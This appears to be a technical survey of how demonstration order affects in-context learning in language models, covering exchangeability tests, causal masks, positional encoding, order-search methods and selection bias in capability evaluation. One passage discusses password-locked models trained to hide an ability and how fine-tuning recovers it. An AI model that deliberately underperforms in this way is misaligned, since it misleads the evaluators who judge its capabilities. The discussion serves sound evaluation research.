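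Exchangeability requires a sequence to have the same probability in any order, which is stricter than ignoring the order of the prompt. For example, a model could give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss, 0.9 after one head and 0.3 after one tail. These predictions can't depend on the order of past tosses, since there is at most one, but the model gives heads-then-tails a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and tails-then-heads 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that the same gap between ignoring order and exchangeability exists in transformers designed to ignore the order of their context.

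What the imaginary model lacks is the martingale property. A learner has this property if, given the same data, it makes the same prediction for the next observation as for any later one:

$$P(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)=P(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)\quad\text{for all }k\ge 1.$$

The Bayesian learner above predicts heads with probability 2/3. If we sample one more toss from that prediction, it comes up heads two-thirds of the time, which raises the prediction to 5/7, and tails one-third of the time, which lowers it to 4/7. The average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, so the sampled toss doesn't change the prediction on average. The faulty model starts at 0.5, but its average prediction after one sampled toss is 0.6.

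### Martingale tests on language models

Every exchangeable predictor has the martingale property, so a model that fails a test of that property cannot be exchangeable. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, motivate such tests with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to generate results for the other 50, many times, to decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model's average prediction drifts as generated results are added to its context, the model is treating them as evidence, and the forecast depends on which patient it fills in first.

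Falck and colleagues' main test used coins with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 probability of heads. The model read 50 tosses, then repeatedly generated continuations of either 25 or 100 tosses. The researchers computed two statistics from these continuations. One measures whether the average toss changes along the sequence, and the other measures whether later tosses relate to earlier ones in a consistent way. They compared each statistic with the range where it would fall 95% of the time for a Bayesian model.

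With 25 generated tosses, most models stayed broadly within the range. The main exception was GPT-4, on the coins at 0.3 and 0.5. With 100 tosses, models failed more often. GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 but worse than the largest GPT-3, and Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have hurt the two newer models. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when the continuation was half as long as the data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task that described in words whether patients had a symptom and a disease.

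Falck and colleagues acknowledge that failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than failures on short ones. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each step will do so in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. Falck and colleagues therefore put more weight on short continuations and on large deviations. The bell-curve and symptom results meet that standard better than the long runs of coin tosses.

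None of these tests reorders the observed data. If a model fails one, its predictions are not exchangeable, but the test doesn't measure how much shuffling a prompt changes the answer. Passing on short continuations doesn't guarantee that shuffling is harmless either.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly in one sequence, with its earlier answers in the context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five answers the model had given independently removed most of the drift, as did fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

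The stable state was sometimes worse. On a commonsense test, the model got 78% right when asked directly and 50% when Kim and colleagues took the answer from a long unseeded sequence. Fine-tuning also had mixed effects on calibration, so a model that is consistent with itself can still misjudge how often it is right. On a set of science questions, expected calibration error was 0.125 for direct answers, while the fine-tuned model's error was higher with one seed answer (0.194) and lower with five (0.085).

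### What a single order costs

Chlon and colleagues accept that language models fail these tests and ask how much the failure costs. Their measure is log loss, and their standard is a Bayesian prediction $b$ that depends only on the set of examples. The error of a prediction $q$ is the extra log loss that it incurs on average when outcomes follow $b$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q)=\sum_v b_v\ln\frac{b_v}{q_v}.$$

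Let $q_\pi$ be the model's prediction under order $\pi$ and $\bar q$ the average of its predictions over orders. Adding and subtracting $\ln\bar q_v$ inside the sum splits the average error of one order into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J=\sum_v b_v\bigl(\ln\bar q_v-\mathbb{E}_\pi\ln q_{\pi,v}\bigr).$$

The first part is the error of the averaged prediction. The second, $J$, is the extra error from using a single order. It is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, and it is zero only if order does not change the predicted probability of any outcome that can occur.

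Suppose the right probabilities for "positive" and "negative" are 0.6 and 0.4, and the model has two equally likely orders:

| Prediction | Positive | Negative | Error (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.105 |
| Order 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.081 |
| Average of the two | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The average error from using a single order is (0.105 + 0.081)/2 = 0.093 nats. All of it comes from order, because the averaged prediction is exactly right. If the model had given "positive" probabilities of 0.90 and 0.85 under the two orders, the average error would have been larger, at 0.247 nats, but only 0.008 of it would have come from order. The rest would have been error that both orders share, which shuffling the examples can neither reveal nor remove.

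In simple tasks the total error is small. After 256 random binary digits in one order, Qwen2.5-7B's prediction of the next digit was 0.020 bits worse than the Bayesian prediction, and Qwen2.5-14B's was 0.011 bits worse (a bit is 0.69 nats). These figures are for predictions mixed with 1% of a uniform guess to prevent extreme losses. With four possible digits, the errors were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. For order-averaged predictions, Chlon and colleagues report errors of 0.001 to 0.005 bits. They computed those errors slightly differently, but the comparison suggests that order causes most of the small total error.

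The error was larger on a harder task, where the prompt held pairs of digits related by a noisy straight line. Qwen2.5-7B's error was 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 bits after 100. The loss due to order also varies between models. When the prompt held retrieved documents instead of demonstrations, averaging over orders reduced the loss by about 0.10 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B and about 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B. In the MMLU test described earlier, where the ideal Bayesian prediction is unknown, the reduction was only about 0.002 nats.

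Accepting this reply means giving up the claim that a transformer computes an exact Bayesian prediction for every order of the same examples. Chlon and colleagues also prove that large order effects do harm, because predictions that differ a lot between orders must have a high average loss. They restrict averaging to orders that preserve the task, since reordering a story or a proof would change the task.

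Low loss does not guarantee a stable top answer, however. If the right probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and the model gives "positive" 0.57 under one order and 0.43 under the other, each order adds only 0.01 nats of loss, but switching between them changes the top answer.

Chlon and colleagues also looked inside the models for information that doesn't depend on order. A simple linear formula could recover the number of ones so far and the length of the sequence almost perfectly from the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. To test whether Qwen used this information, they ran it on two sequences with different counts and copied a small part of the activations, chosen to carry the difference, from one run into the other. This moved the prediction 88% of the way to the one Qwen made for the sequence the activations came from. Copying a random part of the same size had almost no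 effect. The model therefore seems to compute something close to the right summary of the sequence, which other influences then disturb.

### Changing the position numbers

One of those influences is positional encoding. Attention in a transformer doesn't account for word order by itself, so designers add a signal that depends on each token's position number. Chlon and colleagues changed only these numbers, keeping Qwen2.5-7B's weights and the prompt text fixed. In one version, the count restarted at each demonstration, so every demonstration seemed to occupy the same place. In another, each demonstration kept its internal order but received a random starting number. They used 64 test items per task and 16 demonstration orders per item.

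The order was arbitrary in one task, but the first example had a special role in the other, so its position was part of that task.

| Task | Position numbers | Variance across orders | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order arbitrary | Normal | 0.0051 | 0.616 |
| Order arbitrary | Restarted | 0.0002 | 0.636 |
| Order arbitrary | Random start | 0.0053 | 0.683 |
| First example special | Normal | 0.0022 | 0.124 |
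| First example special | Restarted | 0.0105 | 0.660 |
| First example special | Random start | 0.0202 | 0.379 |

Restarting the position count cut the variance across orders about 21-fold when order was arbitrary. Log loss rose slightly, so the change also removed something useful, or at least put the model in a situation unlike its training. When the first example mattered, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right answer fell from 88% to 52%. The model evidently uses the same position signal in both cases, so deleting it to reduce unwanted order effects also harms predictions that depend on order.

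In a second experiment, Chlon and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on random binary sequences, with four kinds of positional encoding or with none. Without an encoding, the variance across orders was about $10^{-16}$, which is rounding error. With one, it was between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$, which is still tiny. They conclude that order sensitivity comes from the encoding and not the architecture.

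That conclusion is too broad for ordinary language models. The small models pooled information over the whole sequence in a way that ignores order, so by design they could show no order effects without a positional encoding. The experiment confirms that an encoding is enough to create these effects. But most language models also get order information from the causal mask, which would remain if the encoding were removed.

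A simple calculation in the same paper suggests that order effects should shrink in longer prompts. If the encoding influences the prediction through an average over all the examples, its influences partly cancel when the order is random. The upper limit on the effect then falls in proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples would halve it. This fits Bertsch and colleagues' finding that reshuffling a thousand examples changes fewer answers than reshuffling ten. But in a sentiment test by Xiang and colleagues, the share of questions that Llama 2 7B got right in some orders but not others rose from 56% with four examples to 64% with 50.

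### The causal mask

A causal mask stops each token from attending to later tokens by adding minus infinity to their attention scores, which makes their weights zero. A demonstration's representation therefore can't draw on the demonstrations after it, so shuffling changes which demonstrations can draw on more of the others.

If the mask matters, models without one over their input should be less sensitive to order. Xiang and colleagues compared the two kinds of model using ten demonstrations in 20 random orders. For each question, they took the majority answer across the orders. Among the questions where that answer was correct, they counted those that the model answered incorrectly in at least one order. SST-5 is a film-review task with five labels. All figures are percentages.

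| Model | Causal mask on input | SST-5 vote accuracy | Wrong in some orders | MMLU vote accuracy | Wrong in some orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5-XL | No | 48.9 | 19.1 | 47.8 | 10.0 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | No | 36.4 | 6.7 | 53.0 | 11.1 |
| Flan-UL2 | No | 55.0 | 10.1 | 53.8 | 9.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | Yes | 49.0 | 55.7 | 47.6 | 23.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | Yes | 48.3 | 58.4 | 53.2 | 19.5 |
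| Vicuna 7B | Yes | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.4 | 24.7 |
| Vicuna 13B | Yes | 50.2 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 18.3 |

The lowest figure, 6.7% for Flan-T5-XXL, belongs to the model with the worst accuracy on that task, and a model that overuses one label will look stable when the order changes. MMLU allows a fairer comparison because Flan-T5-XXL and Llama 2 13B have almost the same accuracy there. Order affects 11% of Flan-T5-XXL's correct answers and 20% of Llama 2 13B's. The two model families also differ in training data and training method, so the table alone can't isolate the effect of the mask.

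Xiang and colleagues then moved one demonstration through each position from first to last and compared the model's internal representations of it. In Flan-T5-XL the similarity was usually above 0.90, where 1 means identical. In Llama 2 7B it fell as low as 0.55, and the representation from first place differed most from the others. This is expected from the mask, since only the first demonstration has no others to attend to.

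*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) offers more direct evidence from a different kind of reordering. It tested 21 models with causal masks on prompts containing a reading passage, a question and four options. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last, which was nearly the same as with no passage at all. Flan-T5 models lost only 2.3 points when the passage came last. Older models with no causal mask anywhere, such as BERT, lost nothing, but they may have been close to guessing, and a model that is guessing would show no gap either.

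Ok and Lee ruled out two other explanations. Unfamiliarity with the passage-last format doesn't explain the gap, because instruction-tuned models showed the same gap as base models, and five examples of the format recovered only 3.1 points. The models also hadn't forgotten the options by the end of a long passage, because they could repeat them at least as well as when the passage came first.

They then intervened on the mechanism itself:

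| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passage first, attention from options to passage blocked | 69.3 | 42.5 |
| Passage last, option representations copied from the passage-first run | 54.5 | 60.5 |
| Passage last, options repeated at the end | 54.5 | 62.8 |

Copying the representations is the strongest test, because the text and its order stay the same and only the information in the option tokens changes. It recovered 6 of the 15 lost points. Blocking attention lowered accuracy well below the passage-last level, so it must have disrupted more than the natural mask does. Asking the models to reason before answering cut the gap from 14.7 points to 7.5, presumably because the reasoning tokens can attend to both the passage and the options.

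Moving a passage after the options is much more drastic than shuffling demonstrations, because the query always comes last and can attend to every demonstration, whatever their order. But in both cases, a later token can't fully make up for an earlier one that the model processed without the right context.

The mask seems to cause little of the order effect in the position experiment, since restarting the position numbers while keeping the mask removed 95% of the variance across orders. But an example in that kind of task tells the model little beyond its own outcome, so the examples before it add little. Earlier examples may matter more for a film review with a borderline label, and Bertsch and colleagues found that examples needed contrasting neighbours to be useful. The relative effects of the mask and the position numbers probably differ from task to task, and none of these studies applied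 both interventions to the same text classification task. The mask cannot be the only cause, since the Flan models still changed some answers.

### First and last examples in the prompt's embedding

In *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering*, Pham, Le and colleagues (2025) recorded the final-layer vector at the last token of the prompt, from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. For each set of five demonstrations, they compared the vectors of all 120 orders. Orders that shared a first demonstration tended to have vectors close together, as did orders that shared a last one, though less strongly. The pattern appeared in several model families, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and in both classification and reasoning tasks.

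The causal mask may explain the role of the first example. The first token can attend only to itself, so its representation is the same in every prompt that starts with it. Pham and colleagues prove that in an idealised transformer, with infinitely many layers and some strong simplifications, all tokens converge to a single point, and that with a causal mask the first token alone determines that point. In this model, two prompts with the same first token therefore end up with the same final vector, whatever else they contain.

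However, the proof concerns the first token rather than the first example, which is what the clusters are based on. In the film-review prompts shown earlier, every order begins with the word "Review", so the theorem would put all 24 orders at the same point and predict that order has no effect. The same is true for models that add a standard start token to every prompt. The theorem helps explain why the start of a prompt has a strong influence, but not why different first examples lead to different answers.

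Pham and colleagues found firmer support by training small transformers with and without a causal mask and with and without positional encoding, then measuring how strongly each part of a prompt affected the final vector. The beginning had an unusually strong effect only in models with the mask. The effect of the end depended on the combination of mask and encoding type. In Qwen2.5-72B, 80 to 90% of the last token's attention went to the first token over the first 40 layers, and attention to the end of the prompt grew only in the final layers.

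A stronger influence of the first example can be consistent with the recency bias in GPT-3. The distance between vectors reflects every change in the model's state, including changes that don't affect the probabilities of the labels. The last example could therefore move the vector less and still have more effect on the choice between "positive" and "negative".

### Designs that remove order

Letting all the demonstrations attend to each other would remove the mask's asymmetry. Xiang and colleagues warn that changing a trained model's mask without retraining would badly damage the model, and retraining takes a lot of data. A model could in principle learn to put the examples into a standard order before using them, but *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a causal transformer built only from attention layers cannot learn to undo a permutation.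 It can if the prompt includes extra blank tokens after the input, which give it room to write the rearranged version. Reasoning tokens may have helped in Ok and Lee's test for a similar reason.

Another option is Batch-ICL. As *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) describes it, the method runs each example in its own one-shot prompt, measures how that example shifts the label probabilities, and combines the shifts. The examples have no order because no prompt contains more than one. However, the method needs one run per example, published tests cover only classification, and the model can't learn by comparing examples.

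*MHA-RAG* (2025) replaces the examples in the prompt with a few learned vectors. Each vector is an attention-weighted sum over the examples, and a sum is the same in any order, which gives a short proof that reordering the examples doesn't change the vectors. The method requires training an additional component. Like restarting position numbers, any such design would also discard order when it carries information.

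Some methods for reducing order sensitivity leave the model's weights unchanged and are easy to try, but they didn't work on Llama-3.2-3B in *Towards Order Fairness* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Adding an instruction to ignore the order of the texts changed accuracy by less than half a point on all five datasets. PINE, which changes the attention pattern and position numbers when the model runs, lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points and made the answers less consistent.

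### Training for stable answers

A model can keep its causal mask and still learn to depend very little on order. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a transformer trained specifically to make Bayesian predictions from small datasets. Across ten shuffles of 20 examples from a simple two-class problem, its predictions barely changed and stayed close to the ideal. That model does only statistical prediction, so the result may not carry over to general language models.

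Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Vicuna models without labels for the test questions. One part of the training pushes the representation of an early demonstration towards the one it gets when placed last. The other pushes the model's final state towards the average over several orders. Among the SST-5 questions that Llama 2 7B got right by majority vote across orders, the share it got wrong in some orders fell from 57% to 16%. The accuracy of the majority vote rose from 50.1% to 51.8%. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the share fell from 75% to 10%. The gain was smaller for prompts longer than those in training. After training with ten examples per prompt, the share fell only from 64% to 39% on prompts with 50 examples.

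Xiang and colleagues attribute this to early tokens gaining access to information from later ones, but the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting an early token's representation. More likely, the model learns to give an example the average of the representations it would have in last place across the prompts it could appear in.

A model can give the same answer in every order and still be wrong. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters in three ways: on 2,000 prompts per task, on eight shuffled copies of each of those prompts, and with their own method, which uses reinforcement learning. They measured consistency as the share of eight orders that gave the most common answer. The table shows accuracy and then consistency, in percent, averaged over the three models. They reordered the demonstrations in the first three tasks and the retrieved documents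 in the last two.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Shuffled copies | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 (reviews) | 91.0 / 98.5 | 89.6 / 99.3 | 91.4 / 99.2 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 26.9 / 56.2 | 20.1 / 58.1 | 27.2 / 57.0 |
| CM17K (maths) | 18.3 / 69.3 | 12.8 / 76.8 | 18.8 / 69.1 |
| SearchQA (documents) | 62.3 / 81.6 | 61.5 / 87.1 | 65.8 / 84.4 |
| SQuAD v2 (documents) | 77.6 / 89.1 | 67.9 / 86.9 | 79.0 / 89.5 |

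Training on shuffled copies usually made the answers more consistent and less accurate. Chu and colleagues infer that the models learned to be consistent by repeating wrong answers. Overfitting is another possibility, since each model was trained on the same 2,000 questions eight times.

The reinforcement learning method avoided the loss of accuracy, but with demonstrations it improved consistency by only about half a point on average across the nine combinations of model and demonstration task. The gains were clearer on SearchQA.

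The method generates one answer for each of eight orders of a question and scores it 1 if correct and 0 if not. Write $r$ for that score, $\bar r$ for the average over the eight orders and $m$ for the average over the whole batch of questions. The training signal combines a part for the group of orders and a part for the single answer:

$$A=\alpha(\bar r-m)+(1-\alpha)(r-\bar r).$$

Chu and colleagues describe the first part as a reward for stability, but they set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which cancels $\bar r$ and leaves $A=\tfrac12(r-m)$. A correct answer therefore gets the same $A$ whether or not the model got the other seven orders right. At this setting, the method only rewards correct answers to shuffled prompts, and any gain in consistency comes from that.

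The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is also uneven, because the reinforcement learning runs used all 16,000 shuffled prompts, half for fine-tuning and half for the reinforcement stage, while the ordinary runs used 2,000. Eight orders cover a third of the 24 possible with four demonstrations, but almost none of the 21 trillion possible with the 16 demonstrations in the SST-2 prompts. Chu and colleagues note that sampling more orders would further increase the computation needed for training.

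## Capability elicitation: how far one order understates a model

If a model answers 70% of a test's questions correctly, it can do at least that well, allowing for sampling error and lucky guesses, and it may do better with another prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself. For translating French words, it could tell the model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French-English dictionary. One good prompt can therefore show that a model has a capability, but failures with other prompts can't rule it out, because somebody may still find a better one.

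Reordering the demonstrations adds no information about the task, so every order is an equally reasonable prompt. A score from a single random order is one draw from a distribution. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of two points, about one order in six scores below 68%. Even a typical order scores below the best one. A default order can do much worse. In Verma's test of Qwen3-8B, the source's original order scored 34 points below the best of five.

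Evaluators have to judge how hard to look for a higher score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, aims for the score a model could reach with as much extra work as a motivated bad actor would put in, through fine-tuning, prompting techniques or more computation per answer. It also concedes that some further improvement is always possible, so there is no clear place to stop.

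### Searching with labelled questions

Li and colleagues searched over 128 orders, chose one using development questions, and compared its test score with the highest test score any order achieved. In classification, the chosen order reached over 98% of that maximum when the search covered 16 to 32 orders, and 99% when it covered all 128. On tasks with written answers, such as maths problems, it reached over 95% within 64 to 100 orders.

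These shares are less impressive next to what an average order gets. Pooling the published accuracies for 128 orders gives the following, in percent, with the share of the best possible score in brackets:

| Tasks | Average order | Chosen order | Best possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification (3 datasets, 12 models) | 54.2 (91%) | 58.8 (98%) | 59.8 |
| Written answers (3 datasets, up to 11 models) | 31.5 (89%) | 33.3 (94%) | 35.3 |

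So the search gained 4.6 of the available 5.6 points in classification and 1.8 of 3.8 on written answers. (The available gain is itself too high, because finding the best possible order requires the test answers.)

A few models account for much of the gain. Llama 3 8B went from 33% to 64% on DBPedia, while the median gain in classification was 3.0 points. On written answers, two DeepSeek models supplied more than half of the total gain, and the others gained one point on average. The search can also lower the score slightly, as it did for Gemma 7B on DBPedia, where the chosen order scored 83.8% and an average order scored 84.7%.

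The results levelled off at about 250 development questions. If two equally good orders produce different scores on 10% of questions, the difference between their overall scores has a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points with 250 questions ($\sqrt{0.1/250}$) and 1.0 point with 1,000. A set of 250 is therefore large enough to identify a bad order but too small to rank several good ones. Presumably most of the gain came from avoiding bad orders.

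The best example order for one maths dataset did no better than an average order on another. Li and colleagues took the best order for GSM8K and applied it to MATH, where it averaged 14.5% over nine models. An average order there scored 14.8% and the best one 18.8%. When they applied the best order for MATH to GSM8K, it scored 40.0%, the same as an average order, while the best order for GSM8K scored 43.9%.

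This failure is only weak evidence that good orders don't carry over between sets of examples. The maths examples started in alphabetical order, so reusing an order meant reusing a rule such as "put the alphabetically fifth example first". There was little reason to expect that rule to help with a different set. An evaluator does have to repeat the search for each new set, but a more meaningful order, such as one by difficulty or the smooth orders of the long-prompt experiments, might still carry over.

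### Choosing an order without labels

An evaluator with only a handful of labelled examples can't spare 250 for a search. Lu and colleagues got around this by having the model write its own test inputs:

1. Build a prompt from each of the 24 orders of four examples.
2. Let the model continue each prompt. It usually produces a new example in the same format, such as an invented film review with a label.
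3. Discard the labels, which may be wrong, and pool the invented texts from all the orders into one probing set.
4. Have the model classify the whole probing set under each order.
5. Rank the orders by how evenly the predicted labels are spread, and keep the top four.

The ranking uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. If $p_v$ is the share of the probing set that receives label $v$, the score for an order, which Lu and colleagues call GlobalE, is

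$$-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v.$$

The entropy of the predicted labels is 0.20 for an order that makes the model label 95% of the texts "positive" and 0.67 for one that gives a 60/40 split, close to the two-label maximum of 0.69. Choosing high-entropy orders removes the lopsided ones that caused most of the failures in the original experiments. A variant, LocalE, averages the entropy of the label probabilities for each text, which penalises orders that make the model very confident about every text.

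On average, GlobalE improved accuracy by 13% in relative terms and LocalE by 9.6%. Averaging GlobalE's results over the eleven tasks gives these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | All orders | Orders chosen by GlobalE | Best four orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 0.1B | 51.9 | 56.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-2 0.3B | 50.7 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-2 0.8B | 57.5 | 67.0 | 72.2 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 61.8 | 69.4 | 74.6 |
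| GPT-3 2.7B | 62.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3 175B | 80.6 | 81.7 | 84.2 |

For the five smaller models, the method closed 40 to 65% of the gap between an average order and the best four. The largest model gained only about one percentage point. Splitting the four labelled examples, with two for the prompt and two for testing, worked less well. With the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on SST-2, the split raised accuracy from 66.8% to 71.4%, while GlobalE raised it to 81.8%.

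The method can reject a broken order but cannot recognise a good one, because evenly spread labels can still be wrong. It also assumes that the invented texts are reasonably balanced, which may not hold for a task with a rare class. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* points out that entropy scores of this kind need a fixed list of possible answers, so they are undefined for a written solution or a program.

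### Learning which orders work

Random search treats every order as a fresh guess and learns nothing from the orders it has already tried. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, instead learn a probability distribution over orders, using the Plackett-Luce model, an old statistical model of rankings. Each example $i$ has a score $\theta_i$. The model fills the prompt from the front, choosing each next example from those that remain with probability proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. The probability of an order $\pi$ of $n$ examples is

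$$P(\pi)=\prod_{r=1}^{n}\frac{e^{\theta_{\pi(r)}}}{\sum_{j=r}^{n}e^{\theta_{\pi(j)}}}.$$

Suppose examples A, B and C have $e^{\theta}$ values of 4, 2 and 1. The order A, B, C then has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 0.38, and C, B, A has probability 1/7 × 2/6 = 0.05.

The search starts by giving every example the same score, which makes every order equally likely. In each of 15 rounds it draws 15 orders, measures their accuracy on labelled questions, keeps the best three and adjusts the example scores to make orders like those three more likely. It then draws ten orders from the final distribution and picks the one that does best on separate validation questions. In total, the search draws 235 orders and uses 1,000 labelled questions, 800 for the rounds and 200 for the final choice.

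A single set of scores can express "this example belongs near the front" but not "B works well straight after A". Batorski and Swoboda therefore also tried a mixture of four Plackett-Luce distributions. These are its average accuracies over five classification tasks, compared with the examples' original order and a random search over the same number of candidate orders:

| Model | Examples | Original order | Random search | Plackett-Luce mixture |
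| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 71.2 | 73.6 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 72.6 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | 73.4 | 74.7 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 70.7 | 73.3 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 73.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 73.5 | 77.0 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 76.3 | 78.0 | 79.9 |

Random search gains 2.3 points on average, and the learned distribution adds another 1.2. The gains vary a lot by task. On Subj, which involves classifying sentences as subjective or objective, the mixture beat the original order by 5 to 9 points. On a set of film reviews where both models already scored above 90%, it never gained a full point.

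The Plackett-Luce method also works on maths problems, since it only needs a way to mark the final answer. But one of the maths results casts doubt on comparisons with random search. With four examples from GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B scored 36.1% after random search and 40.9% after the Plackett-Luce search. Four examples have only 24 orders, and 235 random draws would almost certainly include all of them, so a better search can't explain the difference. The random search may have had less data for comparing orders. Batorski and Swoboda say that it scored its candidates on the validation set. If that means the 200 questions held back for the final choice, the Plackett-Luce method had five times as many questions in total.

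They also tested GlobalE and LocalE on the classification tasks and found small gains or none. But they describe both methods as favouring orders that make the model confident, the reverse of what Lu and colleagues proposed, so these results are weak evidence against the original versions.

### How luck inflates the best score

Picking the highest of many scores favours orders that were lucky on those particular questions. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for it. They studied models that rewrite their own instructions, but the same reasoning applies to orders. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ the share of their variance that reflects real differences in quality, and $\kappa_K$ the expected maximum of $K$ independent draws from a standard bell curve. On average,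 the measured lead of the best of $K$ orders over the mean is $\sigma\kappa_K$, of which only $h^2\sigma\kappa_K$ is real. The score therefore overstates the winner by

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

With a standard deviation of two points, roughly the average that Li and colleagues found, the leads are as follows:

| Orders tried | $\kappa_K$ | Measured lead | Real lead if half the variance is real | Real lead if it is all chance |
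| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 128 | 2.59 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 0 |

An evaluator who tries 128 equally good orders should expect the best one to score about five points above average. Chance alone could produce a lead this large, so the evaluator has to test the winning order on fresh questions to find out whether any of the lead is real. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that fresh data keeps the choice of prompt from biasing the estimate, which is necessary even though the model's weights never change during the search.

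The bias can be large when the selection set is small. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their instructions and kept whatever scored best. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen questions when the selection set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. These loops reused the same questions over many rounds, so a single search over orders should inflate the score less.

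In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied prompt tuning for eleven open models on maths and law questions. When they scored the winning prompt on the same questions they had used to select it, the result was 1 to 3 points above their reference value. I would not attribute that whole gap to luck, because the reference is close to a plain average over the candidate prompts, and the winner may really be better than average. When they chose winners on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, the winners scored 0.7 to 0.9 points below their original scores, which is probably nearer to the size of the bias.

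Unseen questions remove the bias but add sampling error. Hu and Tang found that 64 unseen questions corrected the reported gain on average but left individual estimates off by about six points. Even with 500 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of two points, which is as large as many of the gains being measured.

An inflated score on a test of dangerous capabilities at least errs on the side of caution, but it is no longer a lower bound on what the model can do. It also distorts comparisons, because a model given 128 chances will tend to outscore an equally able one given a single chance.

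### Questions that no order fixes

The MMLU test by Chlon and colleagues, described earlier, gives an idea of how much choosing the best order could improve on averaging over orders. Qwen2.5-7B's order-averaged prediction was wrong on 359 questions, and on 319 of these the model was wrong in all 16 orders. Choosing the best order for each of the other 40 would add 3.3 points, but that would require already knowing the answers. Using a single order for the whole test would add less.

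Eight demonstrations can be arranged in 40,320 orders and only sixteen were tried, so the model might answer some of the 319 questions correctly in an untried order. It is unlikely to do so for many of them, because reordering barely changed its probabilities. For a typical question, the probability of the right answer had a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points across orders. But this combination of model and test is one of the less sensitive to order, and a search over orders can find much larger gains elsewhere, as it did for Llama 3 8B on DBPedia.

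Other parts of the setup can matter far more than order. Li and colleagues got an average of 59% on GSM8K from the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, before any searching. Batorski and Swoboda's best average with the instruction-tuned version was 43%, after searching. The two papers may have used different questions, but the gap is too big for that to be the main reason. More likely, the prompts differed in how much working the model wrote out before answering, or the scoring differed. An evaluator who optimised the order in the weaker setup would have gained a few points but still missed at least 16 that the model could have scored.

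Fine-tuning is even stronger. Greenblatt and colleagues tested it on models they had trained to hide an ability, which the next section describes. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, about as many labelled questions as an order search uses. Someone who has that many and can train the model will usually do better by fine-tuning.

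An order search needs only a way to grade answers, whereas this kind of fine-tuning needs good solutions to imitate. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered less performance when the solutions came from a weak model. Reinforcement learning can work from grades alone, but in their experiments it sometimes failed when none of the model's initial attempts were good enough to reinforce.

### When a search is worth the cost

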